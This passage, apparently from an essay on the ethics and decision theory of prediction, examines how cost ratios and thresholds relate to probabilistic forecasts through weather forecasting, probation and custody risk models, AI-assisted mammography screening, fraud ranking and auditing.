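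But somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be. A range of 0 to 100 per cent is always correct but useless, and a narrower one may be wrong. Publishing several ranges, or the full distribution, leaves more of this choice to users. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims for its readers.

Recent work tends to set conditions on Jeffrey's ideal. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* considers it achievable when the choice of method adds little uncertainty about the estimate and users are unlikely to misunderstand the report. Dressel (2022) concludes in *Inductive risk* that nothing forces an ideal scientist to make moral judgements of this kind, but that the scientist sometimes should. Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply in *Individual values and inductive risk*. *To hedge or not to hedge*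 supports hedging when a claim depends on standards that many people don't share.

Even when forecasters report only probabilities, someone must also choose which options and outcomes to consider. A speaker at the 2026 AAP philosophy conference argued that scientists who advise on policy necessarily help to make this choice. In a hospital, the person who defines the event as "pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia that needs treatment" shapes the decision, even if the forecasts are perfect.

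### Weather forecasts for the public

Weather services come closest to Jeffrey's ideal. The US Weather Service, which *Classification vs. Prediction* holds up as an example, gives its rain forecasts as probabilities and leaves the public to decide how to act on them.

A forecaster may have costs of its own, though. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the weather that followed. The channel's short-range forecasts were well calibrated between 40 and 90 per cent, but its low probabilities of rain tended to be too high, and it avoided forecasts of 50 per cent. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), it rained only about 5 per cent of the time when the channel gave a 20 per cent chance. Silver reports that this was deliberate, because viewers resent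 unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

A broadcaster that overstates the chance of rain to avoid annoying its viewers includes its own costs in the forecast, and the viewers then add theirs. Suppose a market trader can hire a cover for 100 euros a day to protect stock worth 1,000 euros. The trader should hire it when the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the forecast is 20 per cent on 100 days but it rains on only five of them, the trader spends 10,000 euros to avoid 5,000 in losses. A trader who keeps records could learn to read 20 per cent as 5, but most people won't. Published probabilities may therefore still include the forecaster's costs.

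### Cost ratios fixed before training

Philadelphia's probation and parole department worked with the statistician Richard Berk on a model to identify offenders who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk and colleagues (2009) trained a random forest with a cost ratio of 10 to 1, based on the department's view of how much worse it was to miss such an offender than to flag someone wrongly.

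About 1 per cent of the offenders were charged with one of these crimes. In a test on cases not used for training, the model correctly flagged about 43 per cent of the offenders who were charged and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the others. It produced nearly ten false alarms for each miss, and Berk takes this ratio as a sign that the model reflects the chosen costs.

However, the number of false alarms per miss isn't the same as the cost ratio in decision theory. The doctor with a cost ratio of 99 who treated the 200 patients with an 8 per cent risk made 184 false alarms and 4 misses, or 46 false alarms per miss. If a model makes ten false alarms per miss and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the two kinds of error cost the same in total. The model then costs less than flagging nobody only if it catches more than half of the cases. The Philadelphia model did not catch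 that many.

The officials may still have got what they wanted, because they might have meant that they would accept ten false alarms for every offender the model missed. That is different from thinking a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. To learn the cost ratio, an engineer should ask how many additional false alarms the officials would accept to catch one more offender.

Police in Durham, in the north of England, used a similar method for their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a random forest that sorts people in custody into three groups by whether they are likely to commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none in the next two years. The force used it to help decide who could join a programme offered as an alternative to prosecution. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain that the developers deliberately made the tool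 overestimate risk more often than underestimate it, and call this choice a value judgement built into the algorithm.

HART put about 69 per cent of people in the right group on the data used to build it, but only 63 per cent on later arrests. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, the share it placed in the high-risk group fell from 73 to 53 per cent. Setting the costs in training therefore didn't keep the balance of errors constant, so a force that cares about that balance has to keep measuring it.

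### Scores without probabilities

Some organisations set a threshold on a score without needing to interpret it as a probability. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 9 or lower, and two read each one with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

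The system's developers set the scores so that each covers about a tenth of a typical screening population. With this rule, 100 mammograms need about 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45 per cent. Interim results from the trial showed a saving of 44 per cent. The clinic can plan its staffing from these shares without knowing how many women with a score of 10 have cancer.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists also saw the AI's markings on the images, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the routing.

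It also doesn't show that 10 is the best cut-off. Suppose a second reader would find one extra cancer in every 5,000 mammograms with a score of 9. Second readings at that score are then worthwhile if finding one cancer earlier is worth more than the cost of 5,000 readings. To find the best cut-off, the clinic would have to estimate the probability that a second reading helps at each score.

### When there isn't enough capacity

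Many organisations can't act on every case above their threshold. When every case has the same costs, it is best to act on the most probable cases first. *Classification vs. Prediction* gives the example of a marketer who can afford to reach n people and picks the n most likely to buy. The threshold is then the last selected person's probability of buying.

The cost ratio then matters only for deciding whether to use all the places. In the earlier example of graded forecasts, 200 patients are at 8 per cent and 800 at 0.5 per cent, and the cost ratio is 99. If the hospital can treat 100 people, it should choose them from the 200. If it can treat 300, it should treat the 200 and leave 100 places empty, because treating someone at 0.5 per cent does more harm than good on average.

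Probabilities also show what more capacity would be worth. Treating a patient with a forecast of 8 per cent saves, on average,

0.08 · 99 − 0.92 · 1 = 7 units

so a hospital with only 100 places should pay up to 7 units for another. A ranking alone can't provide this figure.

If the costs differ between cases, the organisation should rank the cases by expected saving. A payment of 1,000 dollars with a 5 per cent chance of fraud has an expected loss of 50 dollars, while a payment of 100 dollars with a 30 per cent chance has an expected loss of 30 dollars. A bank with time for one investigation should check the first, although the second is six times as likely to be fraudulent.

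Capacity can be uncertain, for example when a third fraud analyst is available only half the time. *A New Perspective on Classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking cases by expected payoff is still best, provided the payoffs are estimated correctly. The third-ranked case is less likely to receive attention than the first two.

They also argue that training should account for how many cases analysts can investigate. An ordinary classifier is trained to be accurate on every case, including the many that no analyst will reach. Their model instead learns to rank cases, with most of the emphasis on those likely to be investigated, and it produced higher expected profits than classification on a range of business data. This is another version of the argument that a limited model should be accurate where decisions depend on it. Because the model is trained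 for a particular capacity, a bank that hires more analysts may need to retrain it.

### When the costs change or users differ

When costs change, an organisation with forecasts moves the threshold, and one with a weighted model can move the cut-off if it has kept the scores. For an ideal model trained with a weight of w, the right cut-off for a new cost ratio r is

w / (w + r)

If a classifier was trained with a weight of 99 and the cost ratio later falls to 50, the cut-off on its score moves from 50 to 66 per cent. This adjustment is unreliable if the model is too simple or is a large network trained for a long time. An organisation that kept only the classifier's verdicts, and not its scores, has to retrain it or go back to the developer.

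The same formula can serve several users with different costs. A developer could instead train a separate classifier for each user, but would then have to test and maintain them all, and might have to explain why one classifier labels a patient safe and another doesn't. With a single set of forecasts, users who disagree can see whether they differ about the risk or about the costs.

Differences among users don't always justify letting each of them choose a threshold. People can reasonably disagree about when to carry an umbrella, but two custody officers with different thresholds would treat similar suspects differently. Betz bases the ideal of value-free science partly on personal autonomy and partly on democracy, which requires legitimate institutions to set collective goals. By that reasoning, a patient's own preferences should influence the threshold for an operation, while a legislature,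 court or public authority, rather than the officer reading the forecast, should set the threshold for supervising offenders.

### Audit and accountability

When an engineer chooses the weights, a moral decision can look like a technical one. The Prindle Institute (2021), discussing Karaca's work, says that whoever creates the model becomes responsible for the moral judgements it requires. That is a heavy responsibility for someone who may have picked a weight to correct for class imbalance. Philadelphia took a better approach by asking officials for a cost ratio before training the model, and in principle any organisation could do the same.

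Keeping forecasts and thresholds separate makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Suppose auditors learn that a clinic treated all 1,000 patients, 980 of them needlessly. If the records show the graded forecasts, the threshold must have been below 0.5 per cent, which implies a cost ratio above 199, and the auditors can ask who approved it. If the records show the inflated forecasts and a threshold of 1 per cent, the forecasts were at fault. A plain classifier's records would show only that its output was "treat" for all 1,000 patients, so the auditors could not tell whether the forecasts or the threshold was at fault.

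Some audits are difficult with either design, because acting on a prediction can make it impossible to see what would otherwise have happened. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can check its forecasts directly only for people it lent to, unless it approves a few doubtful applicants at random.

Publishing forecasts can also leave nobody accountable for the threshold. The developer may assume that users will set one, while the users keep the software's default of one half. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore such decisions make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". An organisation that uses forecasts therefore needs to name someone to set the threshold, record the reasons for it and review it.

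### Users who misread probabilities

A doctor who thinks 4 per cent is too low to worry about will make worse decisions with a good forecast than with a verdict based on the right costs. Betz mentions critics who argue that carefully hedged advice can lead to bad decisions or be ignored, but says they offer no detailed evidence. He agrees that the question needs more research.

Parker describes a related problem with a set of British climate projections from 2009. The accompanying report advised users to rely on the distribution between its 10 and 90 per cent levels, but acknowledged elsewhere that the projections left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker worries that experts sometimes publish probabilities they wouldn't fully endorse, and that users then take them at face value.

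Labels can also mislead. In the Philadelphia figures, only about 7 per cent of the people the model flagged were later charged with murder or attempted murder. An officer who reads "high risk" as "will probably kill someone" is far more mistaken than one who confuses 7 per cent with 10. Showing a probability next to the label would correct this, although the output of a model trained with costs would first have to be converted into a probability.

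A hospital can show the forecast, the recommended action and the threshold together, for example "risk 4 per cent, treatment recommended above 1 per cent". Doctors who find probabilities confusing can follow the recommendation, and those who know that a patient's error costs are unusual can depart from it.

### Costs that nobody will state

Officials may refuse to say how many needless arrests equal one murder, and doctors may dislike putting a number on a missed cancer. As with scoring forecasts, upper and lower limits are easier to get than an exact figure. Adams and Hand, cited by Flores and colleagues, proposed ranking competing models at every cost ratio within those limits, which shows whether disagreement about the ratio affects the choice of model.

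The exact cost ratio often doesn't affect the decisions. With forecasts of 0.5 and 8 per cent, any ratio between 11.5 and 199 leads to treating the same 200 patients, so a committee divided between 20 and 150 doesn't need to agree. An engineer training a classifier with costs would have asked for one ratio at the start, and the committee might never have learned that its choice made no difference here.

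If experts won't give limits, the organisation can estimate the relative costs from their past decisions. Suppose doctors treat about half of the patients whose forecast is 4 per cent, nearly all of those with higher forecasts and few of those with lower ones. They are acting as if a miss cost 24 times as much as a false alarm, since 0.96 / 0.04 is 24. This figure may surprise them, and past decisions can also reflect habit, fear of lawsuits or a shortage of beds, so the estimate is better as a starting point for discussion than as a policy.

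Whoever decides how much capacity to pay for indirectly sets a risk threshold. A probation department with staff to supervise 500 people closely can supervise the 500 at highest risk without discussing error costs, but whoever decided to pay for 500 places should know what level of risk that limit corresponds to.

### The case for a fixed classifier

A payment system has a fraction of a second to approve a card, which is too little time to consult anyone about error costs. A police force or hospital may want every officer or doctor to apply the same policy, and a fixed classifier prevents them from adjusting the threshold for people they like or dislike. It also lets the organisation decide the costs once, in a meeting where people can object, instead of leaving staff to decide them privately in thousands of cases.

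These are good reasons to fix the decision rule, but a published threshold on a forecast also fixes it. A computer can compare a forecast with 0.01 almost instantly, and the organisation can lock the threshold so that staff can't change it. If it worries that staff will second-guess the policy, it can show them only the decision and keep the probabilities for auditors. It can also review the threshold against outcomes every year without rebuilding the model.
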